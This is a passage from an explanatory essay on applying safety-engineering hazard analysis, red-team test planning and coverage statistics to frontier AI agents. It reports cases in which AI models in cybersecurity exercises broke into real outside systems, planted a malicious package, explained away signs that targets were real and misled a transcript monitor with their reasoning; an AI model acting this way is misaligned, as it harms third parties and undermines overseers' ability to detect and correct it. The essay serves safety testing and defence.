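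The paper's most striking number, about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in the published governance, came from a related method called Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA). It examines an early description of how an organisation or system should work and checks whether every control action has a controller, feedback and a clear responsibility. Carlucci and colleagues found three main patterns:

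- Four control actions had no named person or team to carry them out, including the authority to pause or restrict the AI.
- Four technical safeguards enforced rules, but the documents did not identify who wrote those rules or kept them up to date.
- One officer could expand the use of a model, but nobody had a corresponding power to reduce it.

If a control is missing from a company's public record, outsiders can't verify that it exists, but the company may still have it. For example, someone may well have the authority to pause a model without being named in the documents. Being unable to verify a control matters most for duties that the law already imposes, such as assessing catastrophic risk.

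The STPA had three controllers, seven control actions and eight hazards, and its table lists 22 unsafe control actions. A language model then suggested about 250 possible causes, which the researchers found too detailed to work with, so they had another copy of the model group them into a few dozen general types. For cases where an order to shut down the agent comes too late, they highlighted slow decision procedures and delayed feedback. The researchers warn that using a language model could skew which causes they considered.

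They used a third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), to look at how ordinary variations in people's work can combine. With it they identified safeguards that slowly weaken as a company makes small, reasonable exceptions, and monitoring that still suits an older model after the company has switched to a new one. An analysis of the intended control structure could miss the first problem, because every control might look adequate when the analysts draw the structure.

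Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm that any of these hazards exist inside a real company, and they chose not to rank them. Mylius also lacked a developer's internal information. The two papers are good evidence that STPA can produce plausible, specific questions about frontier AI, but it is still unknown whether the answers would reveal many serious hazards that developers have missed.

### How much the four questions cover

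STPA has four questions for each control action, or $4c$ questions for $c$ control actions, and a team can answer all of them. The control structure for the cybersecurity test has four control actions and therefore 16 questions. As with FMEA, 100% coverage means that the team has covered every item on a list that people wrote.

Analysts can also miss a hazard on a question they seem to have answered. Carlucci and colleagues left the entries for nine of their 28 questions blank, including all seven about duration. Mylius, however, found that a shutdown might last long after the company had dealt with the danger. Part of the difference is that Mylius considered shutting down a whole deployment, while Carlucci and colleagues considered ending a single copy of the agent. But the table doesn't show whether a blank entry means that the analysts ruled out a problem or that they didn't think of one.

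Gaps in the control structure matter more. The table for the cybersecurity test has no row for setting up the network, so analysts never ask the four questions about the outside firm that sets it up. STPA gives them a reasonable chance of noticing the gap, because every process should have a controller that enforces the safety constraints. The tool interface sends commands over the network, but nothing in the table controls whether the network is sealed. An analyst who asked who was responsible for that would soon identify the outside firm.

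The control structure contains no such clue about the tool interface's own internet connection, which is the branch missing from the fault tree. The tool interface already has a controller and feedback, so its row looks complete. An analyst might find the connection by asking where a command could be unsafe, but would probably have to know something about the server first.

Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts using the same sources would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards. This is a known property of such methods, and they did not measure how large the differences would be. Mylius listed 18 hazards for a research agent inside an AI company, while Carlucci and colleagues listed eight for a coding agent in a similar position. The two analyses had different concerns, so they don't compare analysts directly, but they show how much freedom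 the method leaves in deciding what counts as a hazard and how broadly to define it.

This makes it hard to accept STPA as evidence of completeness. Mylius suggests that a safety case built from its results could give developers confidence that they have "not missed any causal factors". The results can support the more modest conclusion that the safety case deals with every cause the analysts found in the control structure they drew, so a controller missing from that structure would also be missing from the safety case.

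Carlucci and colleagues have a good reply to the complaint that STPA is subjective. They say that such methods make analysts' judgements "auditable" without eliminating them. A reviewer can see which losses the analysts chose, which controllers they included and how they got from each loss to its causes. A red team's collection of successful attacks seldom contains this information, so it is harder to work out what the team never considered. Such a structure can also help a reviewer find gaps. Many of the 50 gaps in the published governance became visible only when the researchers looked for a controller and found none.

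The audit's findings still depend on who does it. Reviewers can spot a controller that lacks feedback by studying the diagram, but they need outside knowledge to spot a connection that nobody drew. For the cybersecurity test, the best reviewer might be an engineer from the firm that set up the network. She would know which machines could reach the internet, and she could tell the testers if they had misunderstood what her firm had agreed to seal.

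## Turning a hazard analysis into a red-team plan

The testers of the cybersecurity exercise now have an FMEA worksheet, a fault tree and a control structure, but they still don't know whether the agent would attack a stranger's computer. To find out, they have to turn the hazards into tests and decide how much work to put into each one. They also need to set aside time to look for hazards that aren't in any of the three documents.

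### OpenAI's analysis of Codex

OpenAI did something similar for Codex, an early model that wrote computer code. Its paper on the model, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), included a short hazard analysis, partly to encourage other researchers to publish their own. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) then described the method in detail. A year later, Khlaaf argued that FMEA and other hardware methods do not suit AI.

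The team tested what Codex could do before assessing its risks. They admit that reversing the usual order looks odd, but engineers who assess a valve already know roughly what valves do and how they fail, and nobody knew this about a model that wrote code. In the tests, Codex handled two or three interacting variables but did poorly with four or more. It could not work from a high-level specification such as the requirements for an aircraft.

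The team then listed hazards from six kinds of source, including the model's uses, its design and its economic effects. They rated each hazard's severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable). In one example, a programmer gives Codex code with a subtle bug, and Codex completes it with further defects that put users' privacy at risk. The team rated this hazard 2B, which is unacceptable on their scale. They expected controls such as code-scanning tools to reduce it to 2C, a rating that senior managers could accept or reject. They named red-teaming as one way to verify the controls.

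Testers could work almost directly from that row because it has a trigger to try and an effect to look for, but it lacks a budget and a rule for when to stop.

Another row concerns hostile groups using Codex to help build aerospace or weapons systems. The team rated this hazard as catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could handle only narrow tasks. They wisely called for continuous re-evaluation of its abilities. In the 2026 incidents, Claude models worked alone for between 10 and 34 hours in the runs that broke into real systems. A red team that copies an old model's ratings into a new plan may barely test the hazards that have grown most.

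### A charter for each hazard

A test charter is a short written brief for testing one hazard. Here is one for the example system, with illustrative numbers:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent attacks a machine outside its task while its briefing describes every target as simulated. |
| Set-up | The agent can reach a simulated internet. Its task has no solution on the assigned machines. |
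| Variations | The briefing either lists the permitted machines or doesn't. The signs that a target is real are either weak or strong. |
| What counts as a failure | Any attempt to log in to, upload to or exploit an unassigned machine, whatever reason the agent gives. |
| Budget | 5 tester-days and 400 runs, with 100 for each of the four combinations. |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 400 runs. If one combination produces 10 failures, use its remaining runs to look for the cause. |

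The team should define what counts as a failure before the first run. Otherwise, a reviewer reading the transcripts may excuse a failure because the agent gave a plausible explanation for it.

The number of runs determines how rare a behaviour the testers can expect to see. If the agent misbehaves with probability $p$ in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ runs is

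$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

The team needs about $3/p$ runs for a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a behaviour that occurs with probability $p$ per run. In the UK institute's exercises, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 12%, or 0.4% with stricter instructions. In 100 runs, the team would almost certainly see a behaviour with a 12% rate, but would have only about a one-in-three chance of seeing one with a 0.4% rate. The team would need about 750 runs at the lower rate, so 100 runs for each combination is probably too few where the briefing lists the permitted machines.

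Testers can check for some hazards without running the agent. To test whether the firewall resets to an open setting after a power cut, they can switch the power off and on again, then try to load an outside website.

### Dividing the budget

Suppose the team has a list of 40 hazards and 100 tester-days. An illustrative budget might be:

| Work | Tester-days |
|---|---|
| 8 severe hazards, 5 days each | 40 |
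| 12 moderate hazards, 2 days each | 24 |
| 20 minor hazards, 0.3 days each | 6 |
| Open exploration | 30 |

The team sorts the hazards by severity rather than by risk priority number. Open exploration has no assigned hazard. It includes a brainstorm, which takes three tester-days if six people attend for half a day, and 27 days in which testers try whatever seems promising on the agent itself. Anything serious they find gets its own charter.

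The 30% is a guess, and teams should adjust it with experience. If the explorers keep finding severe hazards that the list lacks, the share is too small. If they find none, the list may be good, or the explorers may think too much like the people who wrote it. The plan should also protect the exploration days, because a manager who is short of time will probably cut them first. A late charter leaves a visible gap in a report, but nobody notices a hazard that the team never had time to look for.

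### Running the open part

EUROCONTROL's guidance has unusually practical advice on brainstorming, most of it from NLR. Participants look for anything that might harm safety instead of asking how functions could fail, so they can find hazards that a list of functions misses.

*Identification of Hazards* recommends a group of four to six people. For an air traffic operation, the group includes a controller, a pilot, a moderator and a note-taker. The controller and pilot must not have helped develop the operation, because people find it hard to play devil's advocate against their own work. The guidance also advises against inviting their bosses or the project leader.

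For the cybersecurity test, the equivalents might be a hacker whom companies hire to test their defences and an administrator who defends a company's network. Neither should have worked on the test. The engineer who set up the test network has knowledge they need, but she built part of the system. She could attend as the expert on the operation, who explains the system for at most half an hour and answers questions.

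Participants in the session should name as many hazards as possible, and nobody may criticise or analyse them. Analysing one hazard can take longer than the whole session, and criticism makes people reluctant to speak. According to the guidance, a list of 100 hazards with five badly worded is better than a list of 20 perfect ones, because analysts can discard the unimportant ones later.

The moderator prepares by searching incident databases and holding a small preliminary brainstorm, but doesn't show the resulting hazards to the group. If the group neglects an area, the moderator names a category, such as passwords, rather than a particular hazard, because specific examples tend to restrict people's imagination.

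The sample programme has four half-hour blocks with ten-minute breaks. People usually identify fewer hazards as a block goes on and may feel that they have thought of nearly everything. According to the guidance, they have usually just become stuck on certain types of hazard, and after a break they are as productive as at the start. This warning is useful for red teams, which may be tempted to stop after a day without new findings.

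Large groups work badly because people can't think of new hazards while they listen to someone else. The guidance suggests splitting them into pairs, or having everyone write down hazards silently and pass the paper on. Automated attackers don't have this problem, since each copy can run without access to the others' ideas, but copies of the same model may well produce the same ideas.

After the session, the moderator and a safety analyst check whether the group covered all the prepared categories and rediscovered most of the prepared hazards without help. If the moderator had foreseen every hazard the group found, the session was probably too restrictive, unless the operation is only a small change to one that people have already studied thoroughly. The moderator and analyst also check the share of hazards that involve human operators, which in NLR's experience is at least half. A red team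 could adapt this last check by counting how many of its ideas are new jailbreaks. If nearly all are, the group has probably thought too little about agents that misbehave without an attacker.

Suppose the moderator of the example session prepared 20 hazards, again an illustrative number, and the group found only six. The team should then hold another session, preferably with different people. If the group found 18, the team could have more confidence in it, but would learn little about hazards that the moderator had also missed.

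The guidance strongly recommends brainstorming before the systematic session, because the systematic session can leave people stuck on functional failures. Brainstorming first does little harm to the systematic session, since analysts work through the same functions and prompts either way. It can also save work. If the team realises that the test doesn't need a physical internet connection, it can remove the cable instead of analysing every way the firewall might fail.

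Most AI developers already have lists of risks, so they have missed the chance to brainstorm first. The guidance describes bringing in new people as crucial in that case. The evidence for this advice is fairly thin. It comes from NLR's experience and the minutes of a 2003 meeting with Bernard Nijstad, whose doctoral thesis was on how groups affect thinking, and the guidance does not report a trial comparing the two orders. But changing the order takes almost no effort, so a team doesn't need strong evidence to try it.

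### What the EU code requires

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), written for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, calls for both a structured search for risks and open-ended testing. Signing is voluntary, because developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission would begin enforcing the Act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026.

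The structured search is in Measure 2.1. Developers list possible risks of five types, including risks to public health and to fundamental rights, and take into account past incidents and near misses. They then identify which ones are systemic, meaning roughly that the risk comes from the most advanced capabilities and could have widespread effects. Four risks go on the list in every case:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
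- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Under Measure 2.2, developers write scenarios for each risk they have identified. Measure 2.1 doesn't prescribe a hazard analysis method, so a developer could use STPA or FMEA.

Measure 3.2 covers open-ended testing. The stated aim of this testing includes finding "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties", which is close to the purpose of the open part of a red-team plan. However, Measure 3.2 is part of the analysis of risks that the developer has already identified, so a developer could probably comply by exploring freely within identified risks, such as cyberattacks and manipulation, without looking for others. The measure also doesn't specify how much of the testing should be open-ended.

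Appendix 3.4 describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods, and requires enough computing power for long runs and repeats. Long runs matter for agents because a test that ends after an hour can't show what a model does in its tenth hour.

### What developers report

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves partly as the company's public summary for the EU code. It describes "structured processes" for identifying risks and covers the same four categories as the code. OpenAI's evaluations test the threats and scenarios identified in its threat modelling. The framework's other sources, such as monitoring after release, outside experts and incident investigations, are more likely to reveal risks that nobody has listed.

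In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to make these as rigorous as the safety cases in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. A hazard list may therefore become outdated during training, before the model reaches its testers.

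Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, combine planned tests with broader exploration. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a "wide-ranging alignment assessment" and a new section describing users' experiences with the model. The new section is a good addition because people who use a model for their own work may notice behaviour that nobody designed a test for.

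In July, Anthropic reported "no new concerning alignment properties" in the card for Claude Opus 5 and assessed the model's overall alignment risk as very low. After the break-ins, the company built a simulated exercise with the flaw that had caused them. It reported in September that Opus 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into an outsider's system, in 31% of 150 runs. The older Mythos 5 did so in 82%, so the behaviour was not new in Opus 5. But readers of the July card could easily have found the phrase more reassuring than they should have.

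The 31% figure also requires careful interpretation, because an automated auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour and Anthropic doesn't know how often the same conditions arise in real use. Whenever Opus 5 took a severely harmful action, it had also correctly stated that the situation was a simulation. A charter for this kind of test should therefore require a record of what the agent says about its surroundings as well as what it does.

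Anthropic now runs this exercise before each release, along with two others based on the summer's incidents. It is also adding impossible tasks, runs with thousands of steps, and settings with several agents. It regards the problem of finding every failure before release as unsolved, and it has added monitors that stop a run if the model probes the limits of its test environment.

### Whether a list narrows the search

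Charters could make a red team worse, because testers with 40 hazards to work through may concentrate on those and ignore signs of a hazard that isn't on the list. EUROCONTROL's advice on the order of sessions is based on the same concern.

A team can reduce this bias without giving up the list by using different people for the open-ended testing and not showing them the list until they have finished. Dropping the list wouldn't remove the bias, because testers would still have habits and favourite attacks, which amount to a list that nobody else can inspect. The team leader can compare a written list with what the open-ended testers tried and see which areas both have neglected.

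People whose thinking the list hasn't shaped are harder to find. OpenAI and the EU code use the same four categories, and an experienced AI red-teamer has probably worked with them for years, so they may look in the same places even if they have never seen the team's worksheet. The example session therefore includes a network administrator, who may know little about AI but knows what tends to go wrong on networks.

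### The 2026 incidents in hindsight

The Claude incidents let us ask which method would have listed a real hazard in advance. The four incidents occurred over seven runs, all in exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular. The earliest was in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic described the other three in July. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company whose web address matched the target's name. Mythos 5 took the name of its malicious package from instructions for a fictional company's staff to install software that didn't exist. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as real.

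| What happened | Method most likely to lead to it | What the analysts would also have needed |
|---|---|---|
| The test machines could reach the internet. | FMEA of the set-up procedure, or STPA | To include the outside firm in the analysis |
| The prompts didn't say which systems were in scope. | STPA, by asking when a briefing could be unsafe | To imagine a network that wasn't sealed |
| A real company shared the fictional target's name. | Brainstorming | Someone who thought of looking up the name |
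| The models explained away evidence that targets were real. | None of them directly | To take milder examples of the behaviour seriously |
| A security firm's scanner installed the malicious package and leaked the firm's credentials. | Brainstorming | Someone who knew how such scanners work |

The open connection is the easiest of these to find. Someone could have tested for it just by trying to load an outside website from a test machine. Anthropic listed checking every route to the internet among the precautions that would have helped.

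The models' behaviour was missed in a different way. Anthropic had already reported that Claude Fable 5 made excuses for fixing prices in a business simulation, and that Mythos Preview had recklessly searched for users' passwords and other credentials. It concluded that the incidents were more severe cases of known problems, not a new kind of failure. In NASA's terms, this was an underappreciated risk, so a longer hazard list would not have helped much. Someone needed to ask what harm a known weakness could cause in a cybersecurity exercise with an open network.

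This table is much easier to fill in now than it would have been in the spring. Anyone who knows the outcome can choose the right part of the system and the right question, and can make almost any method look as if it would have worked. The example system has the same bias, because it is based on these incidents. In the spring, the open connection would have been one row among perhaps hundreds, and analysts might well have rated it unlikely because they believed a specialist firm had sealed the network.

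Reading past transcripts might not have changed their minds. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing a break-in.

A fairer test would use a hazard list that a team had dated and locked before the incidents. Without one, we can say only that several methods had a natural place to record the open connection, but none had an obvious place to record the models' excuses.

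The incidents also raise a problem for the approach Khlaaf and colleagues took with Codex, which puts capability tests before the hazard analysis. The Claude models broke into real systems during capability tests, so those tests need a hazard analysis of their own, done before anyone knows what the model can do.

The red team should also test the supervisor. Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to one of its existing monitors, an AI model that reviews transcripts after a run. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the claim in Mythos 5's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. An STPA team might have anticipated this by asking what feedback the supervisor receives and who writes it. In the example system, the red team should check whether the supervisor does better with a log that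 leaves out the agent's explanations.

People can define a hazard too narrowly even after the event. Anthropic initially focused on the test set-up, which would suggest a charter for checking that the network is sealed. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the model had internet access on purpose in that case, so there was no seal to check. The charter for the example system would cover both cases because it tests what the agent does whenever it can reach machines outside its task, but it was written with knowledge of both.

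## Measuring coverage and estimating what has not been found

Once the testers in the cybersecurity exercise have run every charter in their plan, they will have full coverage of the 40 hazards on their list. Two other kinds of coverage would be more informative but are much harder to measure.

Coverage of the input space is the share of all possible inputs that the testers have tried. Engineers can sometimes try every input to a small program. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) describes software that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no settings, or about 134 million combinations. A 32-core computer could test them all within 24 hours. A language model's input space is far too large for this. A 20-word briefing could be written in $10^{80}$ ways from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Most would be gibberish, but nobody could try more than a tiny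 share of the sensible ones.

Coverage of total risk is the share of the probability of harm that comes from hazards the team has examined. In the fault-tree example, the branches the team drew accounted for a risk of 0.0018 per run, but the true risk was 0.0068. The team had analysed its whole diagram but covered only about 26% of the risk. It could not have calculated that percentage because it did not know about the missing branch.

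A developer deciding whether to release a model mainly needs to know how much of the risk testing has covered, which nobody can measure directly. Engineers instead count something they hope tracks the risk, or estimate statistically what they have missed.

### Structural coverage in avionics software

Aircraft makers generally follow DO-178C, a standard for airborne software that the industry body RTCA published in 2011 and the FAA accepts. Engineers write tests from the software's requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests exercise, which is called structural coverage. The standard requires more coverage where a failure would be more severe.

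Suppose the tool interface in the cybersecurity test has a line of code that starts a run only if the network is sealed and the supervisor is present. There are four possible tests:

| Test | Network sealed | Supervisor present | Run should start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | No | No | No |

Test 1 executes every statement, which gives full statement coverage. Tests 1 and 4 together produce both outcomes, which gives full decision coverage. But if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the code would still pass both tests.

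DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for software whose failure could be catastrophic. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the network, and tests 1 and 3 differ only in the supervisor, so these three tests are enough. They would also catch the mistaken "or". For a decision with $n$ conditions, MC/DC usually needs about $n+1$ tests, while testing every combination needs $2^n$. With ten conditions, that is about 11 tests instead of 1,024.

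Engineers can count the denominator because the code is finite and they can read it. They can find each untested branch, then add a test or remove code that has no purpose. But they can't use coverage to find missing code. If the requirements never mention the tool interface's own internet connection, the software could reach 100% coverage without containing any code to check that connection.

### Why counting neurons did not work

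A neural network runs almost the same code for every input. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training, so a few prompts can run nearly all the code and leave most of the behaviour untested.

In 2017, Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed a substitute in *DeepXplore*. A neuron is a small unit that combines numbers from other units and passes on a result. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates above some threshold:

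$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{\text{neurons activated by at least one test}}{\text{all neurons}}.$$

Other researchers developed finer measures, including versions of MC/DC for neural networks. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that raising neuron coverage led to tests that revealed fewer defects, used inputs that were less natural and pushed the network towards a narrower range of predictions.

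Neurons are as easy to count as branches in code, but they don't correspond to requirements. Each may contribute to many behaviours, and a single behaviour may depend on thousands of them. Tests that activate each neuron once can also leave most combinations untried, since even 1,000 neurons that could only be on or off would have $2^{1000}$ combinations. Nobody has found a set of countable items in a neural network that engineers could finish testing and reasonably treat as covering its behaviour.

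### Scoring a red team's coverage

Red teams more often count categories of failure. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses six, including data theft, misuse of tools and deliberate underperformance. Its system generates attacks on a model, varies the promising ones and scores the replies. The coverage score is the share of categories in which at least one reply scores above a threshold. The paper tests the system on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with and without various constraints.

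| Search | Failures found | Categories triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 47 | 6 of 6 |
| No requirement to cover the categories | 44 | 2 of 6 |
| No limit on the number of prompts | 52 | 6 of 6 |
| Three human experts, same number of queries as the full system | 12 | 5 of 6 |

The score is useful for spotting a lopsided search. Without the coverage requirement, the system found nearly as many failures, but all of them were in two categories. A full score is much less informative. The full system scored six out of six while missing at least five of the 52 failures that the unlimited search found. One failure is enough to cover a category, so opening a single forbidden file counts the same toward "inappropriate tool use" as attacking a stranger's computer.

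The score also rises only when an attack succeeds, so even the most thorough search would score zero against a model with no failures, the same as a cursory one. Because Wei and colleagues measure where failures turned up, someone relying on a clean result can't use the score to learn where the testers looked.

*ASPIRE* (2026), a system for attacking AI agents with hidden instructions, measures variety instead. It classifies each successful attack by its consequence, its method and the place where the attacker hid the instructions. For each classification it uses the Gini–Simpson index,

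$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of successful attacks in category $k$. The index is the chance that two successes picked at random belong to different categories, and a small correction adjusts it for limited samples. It is good at detecting a search that keeps exploiting one easy weakness. It is poor at registering a rare discovery, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose 100 successes divide evenly between two categories, giving an index of 0.50. If one of them turns out to be the first example of a third category, the index rises to only 0.51, even if that example is the most dangerous of all.

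### Estimating the chance that the next finding is new

Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many species they have not yet seen. One solution is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It estimates the missing mass, the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before:

$$\text{missing mass} \approx \frac{f_1}{n},$$

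where $n$ is the number of observations and $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a red team records 1,000 failures and 40 kinds appear only once. The missing mass is about 4%.

This works because any of the 1,000 failures can be treated as if it were found after the other 999. It would have been new if none of the others were of its kind, which is true of 40 of the 1,000. The next failure should therefore be new about 4% of the time.

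The 4% could represent one unseen kind or thousands of very rare ones. Another estimate, Chao1, uses the number of kinds seen twice, $f_2$, to estimate how many kinds are missing:

$$\text{unseen kinds} \approx \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

If 20 kinds appeared twice, this gives $40^2/40 = 40$ unseen kinds. Statisticians treat this estimate as a rough minimum, because extremely rare kinds barely affect the counts. Neither formula accounts for severity, so the unseen kinds may be trivial or catastrophic.

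Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply Good–Turing to the decision to release software. If beta testers are typical users and report every defect they meet, the method estimates the chance that the next user will meet an unknown defect. They call the estimate a conservative upper bound because it is slightly too high on average, but it can be too low in any one test. When they simulated a program with 20 equally common bugs and 25 observations, the estimate averaged 29.3%, compared with a true probability of 27.7%, but it was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of the simulations.

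A stricter guarantee appears in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which quotes a result by McAllester and Ortiz. With probability at least $1-\gamma$, the error is no more than

$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}.$$

For 1,000 failures and 95% confidence, the guaranteed error is about 16 percentage points, so an estimate of 4% means only that the missing mass is below about 20%. The usual error is smaller, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution of kinds. Reducing the guaranteed error to one percentage point would take about 257,000 failures.

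Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas stress that the result also depends on who does the sampling. They contrast users with fuzzers, which are programs that bombard software with automatically generated inputs. How often a fuzzer triggers a bug has little to do with how often users meet it. Similarly, the 4% is the chance that this red team's next failure will be new if it keeps working as before. The chance may be very different for a user with different habits or an attacker with a new idea.

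The 4% is also a rate per failure, not per attempt. If the 1,000 failures came from 100,000 attempts, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind is about 40 in 100,000, or 0.04%. A developer could report either number, and the smaller one sounds much more reassuring.

A red team can calculate neither if it deletes duplicates. Many reports list each weakness only once, and the formula would give a missing mass of 100% for such a list. Teams that want to use the estimate need to record every repeat.

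Analysts also have to agree on what counts as one kind of failure. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies Good–Turing to text that models produce and groups outputs by their wording, so paraphrases count as separate kinds, which raises the estimate. Broader grouping lowers it. If a red team decides that 30 of its 40 one-off failures are variants of jailbreaks it has already seen, the estimated missing mass falls from 4% to 1% without any new tests. A reader can't interpret the estimate without knowing how the team grouped its failures.

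Finally, the system has to stay the same. Developers fix the problems that red teams find, and a fix may expose failures that the old problem was hiding. Suppose the tool interface crashes in half of all runs before the agent can act. The testers record the crash hundreds of times, so it adds nothing to $f_1$. Once developers fix the crash, the agent may misbehave in many of those runs, and the earlier estimate would not have predicted this. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that their estimate covers hidden defects automatically, because a hidden defect can't reach more users than the defect hiding it. But a crash that affects half of users could hide another defect that affects just as many. They also say that the estimate applies only to the software in its current state, so a developer has to collect new data after a major fix.

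### Comparing what two teams found

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Capture–recapture works the same way for failures. Suppose one red team finds 50 kinds of failure and another finds 40, with 20 in common. All three numbers are illustrative. The second team has rediscovered 40% of the first team's kinds. If it found 40% of all the kinds that exist, there must be 100:

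$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{50 \times 40}{20} = 100.$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers each team found, and $m$ is the number both found. Together the teams found $50 + 40 - 20 = 70$, so about 30 remain unseen.

The two hospital FMEA teams each found 50 failures, 17 of which were found by both. The formula gives a total of about 147 failures. The teams found 83 between them, so they would have missed about 64.

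The formula works only if the failures one team finds are no easier than average for the other to find. Shared blind spots break this condition. Suppose there are 60 more kinds of failure that neither red team can find, perhaps because both look only for failures caused by attackers. The teams would still find 50 and 40 kinds, with 20 in common, so the estimate would still be 100. But the true total would be 160, with 90 unseen instead of 30.

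The same thing happens to a lesser degree whenever some failures are easier for both teams. Let $\bar{p}$ and $\bar{q}$ be the two teams' average chances of finding a failure, and $c$ the covariance between those chances across failures, which is positive if the same failures tend to be easy for both. The estimate then comes out at roughly

$$N \times \frac{\bar{p}\,\bar{q}}{\bar{p}\,\bar{q} + c},$$

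which is too low whenever $c$ is positive. It would be too high if the teams specialised in different areas and so rarely overlapped. An overestimate is the safer mistake, which is a good reason to choose teams with different backgrounds.

Separate teams can share blind spots. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independent errors would predict. Red-teamers who use the same published attacks seem at least as likely to miss the same things.

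### Runs without a failure

Testers who have seen no failures at all can still limit how often failures occur. Since a team needs about $3/p$ runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure with probability $p$ per run, $n$ clean runs give an upper limit on $p$, known as the rule of three:

$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{n} \quad \text{at 95\% confidence.}$$

After 10,000 runs with no observed failures, the testers can say the failure rate is probably below about 3 in 10,000. This limit applies to all the failures they would have recognised, including any they had not anticipated, so they don't need a list of hazards.

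At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes about 4.6, so *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* calls for 4.61 million clean tests to support a rate of one in a million. The small programs it describes run 320 tests a second on each processor core, so a 32-core computer could finish in about eight minutes. If each run of an AI agent took an hour, the same number of tests would take about 526 years one after another, although a developer could run thousands of copies at once.

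Even that would not be enough for aviation's rarest failures. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours before its first failure, so engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one. By the rule of three, supporting the FAA's limit of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour requires three billion hours without a failure, or 60 times the lifetime flying of the hypothetical 1,000-airplane fleet.

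Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as engineers find them and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input was 98% with one bug removed and 0.08% with six removed. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the target, and finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

The other shortcut is to have three separately written programs vote on each answer. If each fails about once in 100,000 hours and their errors are independent, two will almost never fail together. But shared errors might make them fail together once in ten million hours. Engineers could run the system for 100 years and probably never see that happen, so they would wrongly conclude that the errors were independent.

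Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds are "relatively modest". Aviation authorities require a rigorous development process for software rather than a failure probability. DO-178C, including its coverage rules, provides guidance for that process.

AI developers can learn a lot from establishing that a failure occurs in fewer than 3 in 10,000 runs. But Butler and Finelli's argument means that developers can't use tests that find no failures as their only evidence that a model that could cause a catastrophe meets aviation's level of safety.

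The rule of three also requires independent runs. Red teams often make hundreds of versions of one attack, and if the model resists one version it will probably resist the others. If the 10,000 runs were really 100 attacks with 100 near-identical wordings of each, the testers would have closer to 100 independent trials, which raises the limit from 0.03% to 3%. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) corrects for this by measuring how many building blocks each pair of jailbreaks has in common. If $n$ equally weighted jailbreaks all have the same similarity $\rho$ to each other, its formula simplifies to

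$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

With an illustrative similarity of 10%, 100 jailbreaks count as about nine independent ones. A human attacker's attempts are not independent either, because the attacker learns from each refusal. This learning makes human attackers better at finding failures but their success rates harder to interpret.

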